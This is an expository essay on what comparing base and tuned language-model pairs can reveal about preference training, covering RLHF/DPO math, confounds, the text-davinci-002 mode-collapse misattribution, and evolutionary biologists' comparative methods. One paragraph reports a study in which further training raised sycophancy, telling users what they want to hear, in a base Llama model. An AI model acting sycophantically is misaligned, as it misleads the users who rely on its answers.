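# Inferring the effects of preference training from a handful of base and tuned model pairs

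## What happens between a base model and its tuned release

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two answers is better. The best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO), and developers commonly apply one of them before releasing a chat assistant. Researchers would like to know what preference training changes besides how well people like the answers, such as how confident a model sounds, how varied its writing is, and how readily it agrees with the user.

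The easiest way to study the effects of preference training is to compare a model's base and tuned versions. Many developers publish both the base model, as pretraining left it, and a tuned model, the assistant version they made from it, usually labeled "instruct", "chat" or "it". Anyone can download such a pair and put the same questions to both models, but the differences may not be due to preference training alone, because the tuned model has usually been through several other steps, many of them undisclosed. The available pairs also come from a handful of developers whose models resemble one another, so ten pairs may provide far less evidence than ten independent cases would.

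### The usual order of training

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts ordinary text well, often using 5 to 50 trillion tokens of web pages, books and code (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then mentions the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A tuned model made from the same base answers in a full sentence, adds that Bush served two terms, then stops.

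Most developers now finish pretraining with a shorter phase on selected data, which they call mid-training. The best-documented example is Olmo 3, a set of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data and checkpoints of every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of mid-training weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. The mid-training mix deliberately includes some instruction data, so the base model has already been trained on text in the style of an assistant. All training after the base release counts as post-training.

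Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The objective is still next-token prediction, but the text is now prompts with example answers, and typically only the answers count towards the loss. SFT datasets have grown much larger. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that set the pattern for RLHF on chat models, used about 13,000 training prompts for this stage. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model used 2.27 million examples.

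RLHF then takes two steps. First, Ouyang and colleagues had hired labelers rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. They used the rankings to train a reward model, a copy of the language model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, higher for answers the labelers would prefer. In the second step, the SFT model generated answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trained the SFT model to produce higher-scoring answers. DPO has no separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

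A later addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, for example by testing whether the final number matches or the code passes its tests. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Tülu 3* and placed it last, after SFT and DPO. Safety tuning, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and resist attempts to get around its refusals, often has no separate stage. In Olmo 3's reasoning models, safety prompts make up about 4% of the SFT prompts for the smaller model and 6% of the DPO prompts.

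This order is common but not fixed. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage Amazon recipe in which RLHF comes last, after separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, following instructions and using tools. The recipe in *Thomson* (2026) uses DPO where SFT would normally go, because plain SFT had quickly eroded the model's general abilities.

### What the preference step optimises

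Write π(y | x) for the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x, and r(x, y) for the reward model's score. The standard RLHF objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

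The first term is the expected reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the new model, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the SFT probability. It equals zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, the model could drift towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

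This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Ideal preference training multiplies each SFT probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the SFT model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model scores the first answer one point higher, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the first answer's relative weight by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39. Its weight becomes 0.6 × 7.39 = 4.43, against 0.4 for the other, and dividing both by their sum gives probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption about how scores relate to judgements, a one-point gap means that judges pick the first answer about 73% of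 the time. The trained model gives that answer 92% of the time, so it favours the answer more strongly than the judges do, and a smaller β would increase the difference.

Rafailov and colleagues obtained DPO by running the solution backwards. They solved it for the reward and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model, where the awkward Z(x) cancels because only the difference between two rewards matters. That leaves a loss with no reward model in it:

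$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The preferred answer is y_w, the rejected one is y_l, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In the example above, the expression inside σ equals 1 for the finished model, the same as the reward gap.

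DPO and PPO aim at the same optimum in theory, but they can produce noticeably different models in practice. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same SFT model separately with each method, using the same judgements from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers vote between two anonymous answers. The DPO version scored 67.3 on safety tests and the PPO version scored 79.4.

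### The pair starts from a different place

These formulas all use the SFT model rather than the base model. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues advise making a substitute by first training on the preferred answers alone. Comparing a released pair, however, measures the tuned model's distance from the base model.

In the example, suppose the base model gave the first answer a probability of 0.3. The probability rises to 0.92 in the tuned model, and SFT accounts for about half of the rise. In another pipeline, SFT could have raised the probability to 0.9 and preference training added only the last 0.02, for which a reward gap of about 0.1 would be enough. Both pipelines would have the same base and tuned models, so we could not tell the pipelines apart by asking those two models more questions.

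In newer pipelines, calling the starting point of RLHF "the SFT model" is a simplification. Rufus-Air's RLHF stage starts from a checkpoint that has already gone through seven stages, most recently training in web search. Developers have also begun to drop the KL penalty from other reinforcement learning stages, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3's RLVR. Without the penalty, the earlier model is only a starting point, and nothing in the objective keeps the new model close to it.

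### Splitting up the difference

Take any measurement of a model, such as its accuracy on a test or how often it refuses a request. The difference between the tuned model and the base model on that measurement is the bundled effect, and one can write it as a sum:

*bundled effect = SFT step + preference step + other steps + interactions*

A pair supplies only the left-hand side. The interactions are the difference between the combined effect of several steps and the sum of their separate effects, and measuring them requires switching steps on and off separately. Ettinger and colleagues did this for DPO and RLVR, starting from the SFT checkpoint of their smaller reasoning model. GPQA, in the middle column, is a set of difficult science questions.

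| Training | GPQA | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.8 | 70.1 |
| SFT + DPO | 48.6 | 72.7 |
| SFT + RLVR | 42.7 | 71.9 |
| SFT + DPO + RLVR | 50.2 | 74.1 |

On GPQA, DPO alone raises the score by 2.8 points after SFT, while RLVR alone lowers it by 3.1. If these effects were additive, using both steps would lower the score by 0.3 points. Instead, RLVR adds 1.6 points after DPO, for a combined gain of 4.4. The interaction is therefore 4.7 points, larger than the separate effect of either step. The effects are closer to additive on the ten-benchmark average, where separate gains of 2.6 and 1.8 points predict a combined gain of 4.4 and the actual gain is 4.0. The GPQA figure warrants some caution because each score comes from a single evaluation run and the developers filtered the RLVR problems separately for the two starting points.

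The steps are simpler to separate when a developer releases stage checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each named step. Subtracting each checkpoint from the next gives a difference for each step, and these differences add up exactly to the bundled effect. Any interaction between steps is included in the later step's difference, so a "DPO step" found this way is the effect of DPO after that particular SFT.

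Part of the dependence is arithmetic. The reward gap that raises one answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.92 raises another's only from 0.95 to 0.99, because a probability can't exceed 1. An answer to which the SFT model gives almost no probability stays rare unless its reward is very large, because the formula multiplies the SFT model's probability. On a log-odds scale, the ideal step would be the same size in all these cases, so some interactions depend on the choice of scale. Another part of the dependence comes from the data, because in RLHF a model learns from answers it writes itself, and those answers depend on its earlier training.

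Experiments show that the effect of a training stage depends on the training before it, though not always in the direction one would guess. In *From SFT to RL* (2026), which covers models that look for security flaws in code, DPO after five passes through the SFT data gave a success rate 34.9% higher, in relative terms, than DPO after one pass. But in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models that started from stronger SFT checkpoints could finish well behind models that started from weaker ones after identical reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to SFT examples from a source too unlike the model's own writing. Chang and colleagues found that instruction-following training produced larger gains after reasoning training than directly after SFT.

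SFT may also cause damage that would otherwise be attributed to a later stage. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished base models and found that general abilities outside mathematics held up, while every recipe with a dedicated SFT stage lost 5 to 8 points. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews several such results and concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning cannot be cleanly separated from the state of the starting model.

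### Three questions that get run together

Researchers might compare a base and a tuned model to learn what the release's post-training did, what its preference step did, or what preference training does in general. Each question requires different evidence.

A pair is good evidence about the release's own post-training, but about little else. Chang and colleagues compared three tuned models that different teams made from one base, GLM-4.5-Air-Base. The models scored 76.9, 33.6 and 29.3 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. Because they share a base, the whole spread of more than 47 points comes from differences in post-training. Someone who had seen only one of these pairs would have badly misjudged the other two.

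Isolating the preference step requires the checkpoints from just before and just after it, and few model lines offer both. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) draws its open checkpoints from OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Zephyr. All except Zephyr come from the Allen Institute.

Answering the general question requires many preference steps that differ in their data, method and starting point. Ivison and colleagues varied the data by running DPO with 14 different preference datasets on one SFT model made from Llama 2. The base model scored 32.7 on safety and the SFT model 91.8. After DPO, the scores ranged from 58.1 to 93.1, depending on the dataset. The lowest-scoring model was trained on the 2024 votes from Chatbot Arena. Its preference step lowered safety by 33.7 points, but SFT had already raised it by 59.1, so the model still scored 25.4 points above its base. Someone who compared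 only the base and final models would wrongly conclude that preference training had improved safety.

Some published work still attributes the difference between a base model and its tuned release to RLHF without isolating RLHF's effect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that further training to make answers consistent raised sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, by 19.8% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and hardly changed it in the tuned version. The paper labels the difference an "RLHF effect" and concludes that RLHF protects against sycophancy. The experiment cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT or anything else Meta did between the two releases, though the protection may well be real. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) uses a similar label in its tables comparing base and tuned models, but explains that the label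 is shorthand for RLHF, instruction tuning, safety filtering and format optimization combined, and that Meta releases no intermediate checkpoints. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) also treats the differences within ten public pairs as the combined effect of several training steps, and adds controlled training runs to separate SFT from reward optimization.

### What a typical release leaves out

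Lambert and colleagues called data and recipes the most important and least transparent part of post-training. In November 2024 they found that no developer had released the post-training data for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena. Outsiders therefore seldom know which examples went into SFT, or how many dealt with safety.

The preference method is often unclear too, and even when it is public, the word "preference" can mislead. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answers from a large Qwen model and the rejected answers from a very small one, assuming that the large model usually does better. They collected no new judgments of individual answers. DPO on these pairs raised average scores from 70.3 to 72.9, whereas SFT on the same preferred answers lowered them to 64.5. Findings about DPO on such pairs need not hold for training on human preferences,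 or vice versa.

Distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, also makes the effects of preference training harder to isolate. The SFT data for Rufus-Air came from 17 public datasets, several of which contain answers by DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or OpenAI models. If such a teacher had preference training, the student can pick up some of its effects during SFT, before its own preference training begins. Subtracting the SFT checkpoint would then remove part of the effect the researcher is looking for.

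The correct base model is sometimes unavailable or easy to misidentify. Qwen 3 32B has no public base version. *Coopshift* (2026), which traces seven model lines through their stages, notes that the SFT version of InternLM2 was trained from InternLM2-Base, while the similarly named InternLM2-7B had additional pretraining that the SFT version never received. Anyone who compared the SFT version with InternLM2-7B would mistake differences caused by that pretraining for effects of the tuning.

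## How a supervised model was mistaken for an RLHF model

Someone comparing a base model with a tuned one can misread the pair by using the wrong base model or by being wrong about how the developer trained the tuned model. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an influential early account of how tuning narrows a language model's answers, made both mistakes. In November 2022, janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, compared two OpenAI models, davinci and text-davinci-002, and attributed the differences to RLHF. But OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and davinci was not its base model. The post was first titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", and janus cut the last three words after learning about the training method.

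### Mode collapse and entropy

The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator that sometimes ends up producing a few outputs over and over. Janus used it for a language model's drastic bias towards particular answers or patterns. The usual way to measure how spread out a model's choices are is entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here p_i is the probability of the i-th possible outcome, and the result is in bits. A model that picks evenly among the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 has an entropy of 6.66 bits. If it gives one favourite a probability of 70% and spreads the rest evenly, the entropy falls to 2.87 bits. With a favourite at 10%, about ten times the even probability, the entropy is still 6.45 bits, so a bias that is easy to notice can barely lower the entropy.

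Mode collapse means low entropy on prompts where many different answers would do. Low entropy alone is not a fault, since a good model should put nearly all its probability on one continuation of "The capital of France is".

### What janus observed

When janus asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?", it gave nearly the same reply every time, that there is no one answer and individuals must decide for themselves. The model often assigned more than 99% probability to the token it produced, while davinci's replies varied widely. Janus then edited the reply partway through and let the model continue. After one edit inserted the claim that some people naively take shadows for substance, the model continued from the new clause and ended with exactly the same sentence as before. Janus called such endpoints attractors and found nothing similar in davinci.

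Some people suggested to janus that the tuned model behaved like the base model at a lower temperature. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling. A setting of 1 leaves them unchanged, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely token. If the suggestion were right, raising the temperature should have restored the variety in the replies. Little changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 the replies still moved toward the stock answer until a stray token soon turned them into nonsense.

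Random numbers gave the clearest comparison. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 gave 97 a much higher probability than other numbers. Under other wordings, text-davinci-002's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability anywhere from about 10% to 70%. When janus described the number as the roll of a fair die, the model gave the highest face the most probability. But when janus laid out the request as a Python session, text-davinci-002 produced a flatter distribution than davinci did, so it could still spread its probability, at least in a format that did not look like a question to an assistant.

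Janus also had the model write joke stories narrated by a lawyer hired by Google's chatbot LaMDA. The narrator kept walking out just as the story was getting started. Janus thought OpenAI's tuning data was unlikely to contain many such stories, and inferred that the narrowing had spread well beyond the kinds of prompt used in tuning.

### How OpenAI had trained the model

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the RLHF procedure of Ouyang and colleagues and announced that the resulting InstructGPT models were now the default on the company's paid interface. A footnote added that the versions customers could use came from a "similar but slightly different training method", which OpenAI said it would describe later. It eventually did so in a model index for researchers. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and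 colleagues, 2023) set out the relevant entries.

| Model | What OpenAI said it came from | Tuning method |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | an improvement on text-davinci-002 | PPO with a reward model |

FeedME, short for "feedback made easy", is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model-written answers that labelers rated 7 out of 7.

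The base model for text-davinci-002 was therefore code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained on ordinary text and billions of lines of code. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023) cites the same index for this. Ye and colleagues also point out that OpenAI never documented how training differed between the GPT-3 series, which includes davinci, and the GPT-3.5 series, which began with code-davinci-002. Comparing davinci with text-davinci-002 thus mixes the effect of FeedME with that of an unknown amount of other training.

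This doesn't matter much for the random numbers. In a footnote, janus had already guessed that code-davinci-002 was the real base, and reported that its number preferences were typically close to davinci's and unrelated to text-davinci-002's. The skew towards 97 therefore appeared somewhere between the correct base and the tuned model. Janus did not report the same check for the bugs question or the lawyer stories, so the evidence that tuning caused those results is weaker.

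### How far FeedME is from preference training

The correction does not mean that human preferences had nothing to do with the collapse. FeedME uses the SFT objective, but labelers' ratings decide which model-written answers go into the data. Suppose that training copies the selected answers perfectly, and leave the human demonstrations aside. Write q(y | x) for the probability that the source model gives answer y to prompt x, and a(x, y) for the chance that a labeler gives that answer top marks. The tuned model then has

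$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}q(y'\mid x)\,a(x,y')}$$

This has the same form as the ideal RLHF solution, with a(x, y) in place of exp(r/β). If two answers start out equally common, and labelers give the first top marks 60% of the time and the second 30%, the first becomes twice as common as the second. One round has a mild effect, but if each model supplied the samples for the next, five rounds would make the ratio 32 to 1, or about 97% to 3%.

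Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anything like that happened. In a comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus's separate notice of the correction, a reader relayed an answer from Jan Leike, an author of OpenAI's announcement. Leike said the rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those earlier models had been through RLHF, FeedME could have copied their habits, as distillation does. The human demonstrations alone could also have caused the narrowing. We therefore can't tell from text-davinci-002 whether SFT on purely human-written answers makes a model collapse, but it does show that a model can collapse without any reinforcement learning of its own.

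### How the assumption went unchecked

Janus wrote that the belief that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model had become "an unquestioned assumption", and could not remember how. For months janus had talked to dozens of people about odd behaviour "due to RLHF", and nobody objected. Janus may have taken the silence of apparently well-informed people as confirmation. The acknowledgements of *Mysteries of mode collapse* thank people at Conjecture, Anthropic and OpenAI for discussions, but don't show which of them knew how OpenAI had trained the model.

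The explanation also made sense in theory, because next-token training rewards a model for spreading its probability as widely as the text warrants, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for finding answers that score well. A model with a very narrow output distribution therefore looked like a product of reinforcement learning, and observing one made janus more confident that the model had been trained that way. It would be circular to then use the same observations as evidence of what RLHF does.

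The error continued to appear after it had been corrected. *ArguGPT*, an April 2023 study of machine-written essays, still describes text-davinci-001 as a product of RLHF and text-davinci-002 as the result of the same procedures.

In February 2025, LessWrong users discussed the matter again in a thread titled *openai lied about sft vs rlhf*. The opening post called the episode a "pretty definitive case of lying". One reply argued that OpenAI had not explicitly lied, but that its documentation was easy to misread and the company did little to clear up the confusion, though individual researchers did. Another commenter asked for a single example of someone who had read the documentation correctly between the January 2022 announcement and the model index. The footnote makes it hard to argue that OpenAI lied outright. But whatever its intent, OpenAI misled readers by using the footnote to take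 back a claim in the main text, on the point researchers needed, and by leaving the actual method undescribed for months.

### Testing a model that did have RLHF

Shortly after janus's correction, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which made a better test possible. In early 2023, researchers posting on LessWrong put janus's number prompts to code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The last of these, which was trained with PPO, showed no fixation on 97. Across four prompts, two from janus and two that imitated a computer session, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. OpenAI's interface did not return the probability of every number, so the researchers could only bound some of the entropies.

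They had initially used davinci as the base model themselves, until commenters pointed out the mistake. On one prompt, davinci had looked by far the most collapsed of the three models, but the margin largely disappeared when code-davinci-002 replaced it.

They also gave davinci the lawyer story, and in six of ten attempts somebody soon left. They sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model's output less varied, so the result is not directly comparable with janus's. Still, it suggests that the story's opening, as well as the tuning, may contribute to the walkout.

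The researchers initially theorized that RLHF might preserve entropy better than SFT, because the KL penalty holds the model near its starting point and SFT usually has no such penalty. They warned that the penalty might be too weak to matter. Under the ideal RLHF solution, if a model starts with equal probabilities for all 101 numbers, raising 97 to 70% means increasing its weight relative to each other number by a factor of about 233, which requires a reward gap of 5.45β. If β is 0.5, the gap is 2.7 points, and judges would have to prefer 97 to any other number about 94% of the time. If β is 0.02, the gap is only 0.11 points, equivalent to judges preferring 97 about 53% of the time. A reward model could easily make an error of that size. Labelers who see one or a few answers at a time also can't notice that the model keeps picking 97, and neither could the labelers whose ratings fed FeedME.

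Commenters objected that the entropy of a single token misses much of what people mean by mode collapse. One who had used the models for poetry found text-davinci-003 far more stubborn than text-davinci-002, and davinci the most varied. That impression was not measured, but it is compatible with the number results. Janus had passed on an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, about a model that the company accidentally overtrained on a reward for positive sentiment. Its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Such a model might have high entropy at each token and still always reach the wedding. Comparing whole texts would catch this, but when the researchers tried it with OpenAI's embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers meant to reflect its meaning, the numbers for similar answers were far apart.

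The wedding parties also show that reinforcement learning can cause attractors. Janus cited a second example, an OpenAI summarizer optimized too far against a reward model fitted to human feedback, which wrote its summaries to one template and repeated the same misspellings. Both models were extreme cases, so we can't infer from them what RLHF does at ordinary strength. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 does not settle that either, because OpenAI did not make clear whether PPO had started from text-davinci-002 or from some other fine-tuned model, and it may have used different data for each.

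### The same question in stories

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) compared stories written by three OpenAI models: davinci-instruct-beta (which had only supervised tuning), text-davinci-003, and gpt-3.5-turbo (the model behind the free ChatGPT of the time). The prompts varied the kind of story, the intended audience and the supposed author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation. Each model wrote one story for every combination, which gave 1,458 stories per model and 4,374 in total. Hamilton then used software to group the stories by shared vocabulary. Stories by gpt-3.5-turbo fell into many tight clusters, and names such as Amara, Rachel and Mary recurred regardless of the supposed author. Most stories by the other two models did not fit any coherent cluster.

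Hamilton concluded that successive models suffered from increasing mode collapse and suspected "overalignment". The results fit that explanation poorly, because text-davinci-003 was trained with PPO and davinci-instruct-beta was not, yet only gpt-3.5-turbo was markedly repetitive. OpenAI had tuned that model further for chat in undisclosed ways, and Ye and colleagues suspected that it was also smaller. Hamilton tested no base model, so the study cannot measure how much variety any of the three models lost in tuning.

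Current models still repeat themselves in fiction. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) studied this repetition using published training data, which Hamilton could not examine. It collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including character names, places and professions. In Olmo 3's post-training data, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories, or 3.9%, contain any of these words. The paper concludes that the words' frequency in the training data cannot explain their dominance, and speculates that alignment training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content. The preference step could still be responsible, since it can make a rare answer common. Olmo 3's stage checkpoints are public, so researchers could count the same words in its stories before and after DPO.

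## What biologists learned from comparing a few related species

Evolutionary biologists also have to infer causes from a few related cases that they did not set up. Physiologists studying how desert life changes an animal can't rerun evolution without the desert. Instead, they usually measure a desert species and a relative from a milder place to see whether the two differ as expected. Garland and Adolph (1994), in *Why Not to Do Two-Species Comparative Studies*, argued that such a comparison is very weak evidence of adaptation, meaning genetic change in response to natural selection.

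Garland and Adolph first checked how common the practice was by going through five years of the journal *Physiological Zoology*. Of 316 articles with original data, 229 dealt with one species, 49 with two and 38 with three or more. In 18 of the 49 two-species articles, the researchers drew conclusions about adaptation. For example, one team predicted that the pin-tailed sandgrouse would cope better with heat than a close relative because it also lives in hotter and drier places, and found partial support. Garland and Adolph acknowledged that they had published such interpretations themselves.

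### Why two species are too few

The sandgrouse argument assumes that the two species would be physiologically identical if they had not adapted to their climates. That is very unlikely. They have exchanged few or no genes since they split, so genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies, has made them differ. They have also lived in conditions that differ in more than climate. A researcher who measures enough animals will find a statistically significant difference in almost any trait.

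Suppose someone predicts that, of two species, the one living at higher altitude will have more haemoglobin in its blood. If the species are bound to differ, the prediction has a 50% chance of coming true even if altitude has no effect. Researchers conventionally accept only a 5% risk of such a false positive. Even if adaptation always produced the predicted difference, a correct prediction would only double the odds in favour of adaptation, because chance would produce the same result half the time.

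A plot of haemoglobin against altitude would have two points, one for each species. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the fit is not evidence that haemoglobin and altitude are related. A correlation over N points has N − 2 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of points left over for checking the line after fitting it, and with two species that number is zero.

Researchers usually avoided this problem by measuring perhaps ten animals of each species and comparing the two groups. Such a test can show that the species differ, but even with a thousand animals of each, the comparison would still include only two species. Garland and Adolph compared the mistake to pseudoreplication, which the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert had criticized in field experiments in 1984. Pseudoreplication means counting repeated measurements of one case as independent cases.

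The environment is also perfectly confounded with every other difference between the two species. Garland and Adolph asked readers to imagine an experiment with 20 rats, ten of which get exercise training. Random assignment makes the comparison fair. But if all the trained rats were male and all the others female, nobody could separate the effect of training from the effect of sex. A two-species comparison has this same flaw, which no physiologist would design into an experiment.

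*Revisiting a Key Innovation in Evolutionary Biology* (Huey, Garland and Turelli, 2019) gives a partly invented example: a physiologist compares the heart of a muskrat, which dives, with that of a guinea pig, which doesn't, and attributes the differences to diving. But guinea pigs are also domesticated and live at high altitude, while muskrats live at low altitude, and the two animals belong to rodent groups that separated tens of millions of years ago. Any of these facts could explain a difference in their hearts.

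Comparing two species also can't show which of them changed. Early studies of the Galápagos marine iguana described several of its physiological capacities as adaptations to diving. Biologists later found many of the same capacities in iguanas and related lizards that do not dive, so the marine iguana's ancestors probably had them before they entered the sea.

### Predicting several traits in advance

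Garland and Adolph offered a partial remedy, which is to predict the direction of several differences before measuring anything. If each prediction has a 50% chance of coming true by luck, and the traits are independent, then the chance that five predictions all come true is

$$0.5^5 = 0.03125$$

This is below the usual 5% threshold, and it comes from only two species.

The figure of 0.031 assumes that the five traits are independent. An earlier study compared two lizard species that differ in speed and stamina, and predicted differences in several traits. It did not calculate a combined probability, and Garland and Adolph thought this was right. Heart mass, the proportion of red cells in the blood and stamina tend to vary together, and so do muscle contraction and sprint speed. If all five traits always vary together, the chance of predicting all five correctly by luck is 0.5, the same as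 for a single trait. If they form two independent groups, it is 0.25. To justify 0.031, a researcher would have to show that the genetic correlation between every pair of traits is zero and always has been.

Even if five independent traits all differed in the predicted directions, that would only rule out luck. Some other difference between the species, such as domestication, could have caused all five differences. The test therefore works best when the rival explanations predict a different result.

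### Counting relatives as separate cases

Measuring more species adds degrees of freedom, but how many depends on how the species are related. Felsenstein (1985) made this point in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, which became the second most cited article in the history of *The American Naturalist*.

Felsenstein imagined a biologist who plots brain size against body size for eight species. If all eight had split from one ancestor at the same moment and then evolved separately, the plot would have eight independent points. Suppose instead that they form four pairs of close relatives. The two members of a pair inherited most of their brain size and body size from a recent common ancestor, so their points nearly coincide. An ordinary regression on eight points has 6 degrees of freedom, but the true number here is closer to 2. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation has to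 exceed 0.71 with 6 degrees of freedom and 0.95 with 2. A correlation of 0.8 would therefore pass the test only because the biologist had counted relatives as separate cases.

Felsenstein described a worst case in which 40 species form two groups of 20 close relatives. He generated two traits that evolved independently of each other, and an ordinary regression still found a significant slope. When he marked the points by group, the plot showed two clusters with no slope inside either. The slope came entirely from the difference between the two cluster averages, which always lie on a straight line. Felsenstein put the number of independent data points nearer to 3 than to 40.

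More cautious statistics do not help much. A rank correlation, which makes fewer assumptions about how the data are distributed, came close to significance on the same 40 species. Choosing species at random does not help either. Felsenstein described a case in which two species each give rise to 100 nearly identical descendants. A biologist who draws 50 of the 200 at random still has, in effect, only two independent data points, and will probably find a significant correlation.

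### Independent contrasts on a tree of three bears

Felsenstein solved this by analysing the differences between related species instead of the species' own values. The difference between two sister species depends only on what happened after they split, so it is independent of the difference between another pair of sisters, as long as evolution in one lineage does not affect evolution in another.

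The method also needs a model of how traits change. Felsenstein used Brownian motion, in which a trait changes in small random steps that are equally likely to go up or down. The variance of the total change grows in proportion to time, so species that separated long ago should differ more than species that separated recently.

Garland and Adolph worked through an example with three bears. The polar bear and the grizzly share an ancestor, A, that lived 2 million years ago. The ancestor of all three bears lived 3 million years before A.

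| Species | Branch length (million years) | Body mass (kg) | Home range (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | 2 | 265 | 116 |
| Grizzly bear | 2 | 251 | 83 |
| Black bear | 5 | 93 | 57 |

The calculation repeats four steps:

1. Find two neighbouring tips of the tree that share an ancestor. Here these are the polar bear and the grizzly.
2. Subtract one trait value from the other to get a contrast. For body mass this is 265 − 251 = 14 kg, with a variance proportional to the sum of the two branches, 2 + 2 = 4.
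3. Remove the two species and let their ancestor take their place as a tip. Its value is an average of theirs, in which the species on the shorter branch counts for more. The two branches are equal here, so A gets (265 + 251)/2 = 258 kg.
4. Lengthen the branch leading to A, because its value is an estimate and not a measurement. For branches of length v₁ and v₂, the added length is v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂), which here is 4/4 = 1. The branch grows from 3 to 4.

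The second round compares A with the black bear. The contrast is 258 − 93 = 165 kg, with a variance proportional to 4 + 5 = 9. Only one tip remains, so the procedure stops. Dividing each contrast by the square root of its variance puts both on the same scale, giving 14/2 = 7 and 165/3 = 55. The same steps for home range give 33/2 = 16.5 and 42.5/3 = 14.2.

The two sets of contrasts have a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.87 for the three bears' original values. The correlation is lower for the contrasts because the polar bear and the grizzly are so alike in mass that the original data nearly count one large bear twice. Neither correlation is significant, since with 1 degree of freedom it would have to exceed 0.997. Correcting for relatedness can also strengthen relationships, as in 14 species of *Anolis* lizard, where Garland and Adolph found that it slightly strengthened those among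 leg length, running speed and body mass.

A tree of n species gives n − 1 contrasts, so the eight species in Felsenstein's four pairs of close relatives give seven. In an ordinary regression, those eight species amount to little more than four points, because the differences within pairs are too small to affect the slope much. Dividing each difference by its expected size gives the differences within pairs the same weight as the larger ones between pairs. The 40 species of the worst case give 39 contrasts, only one of which compares the two groups, so the spurious slope usually disappears.

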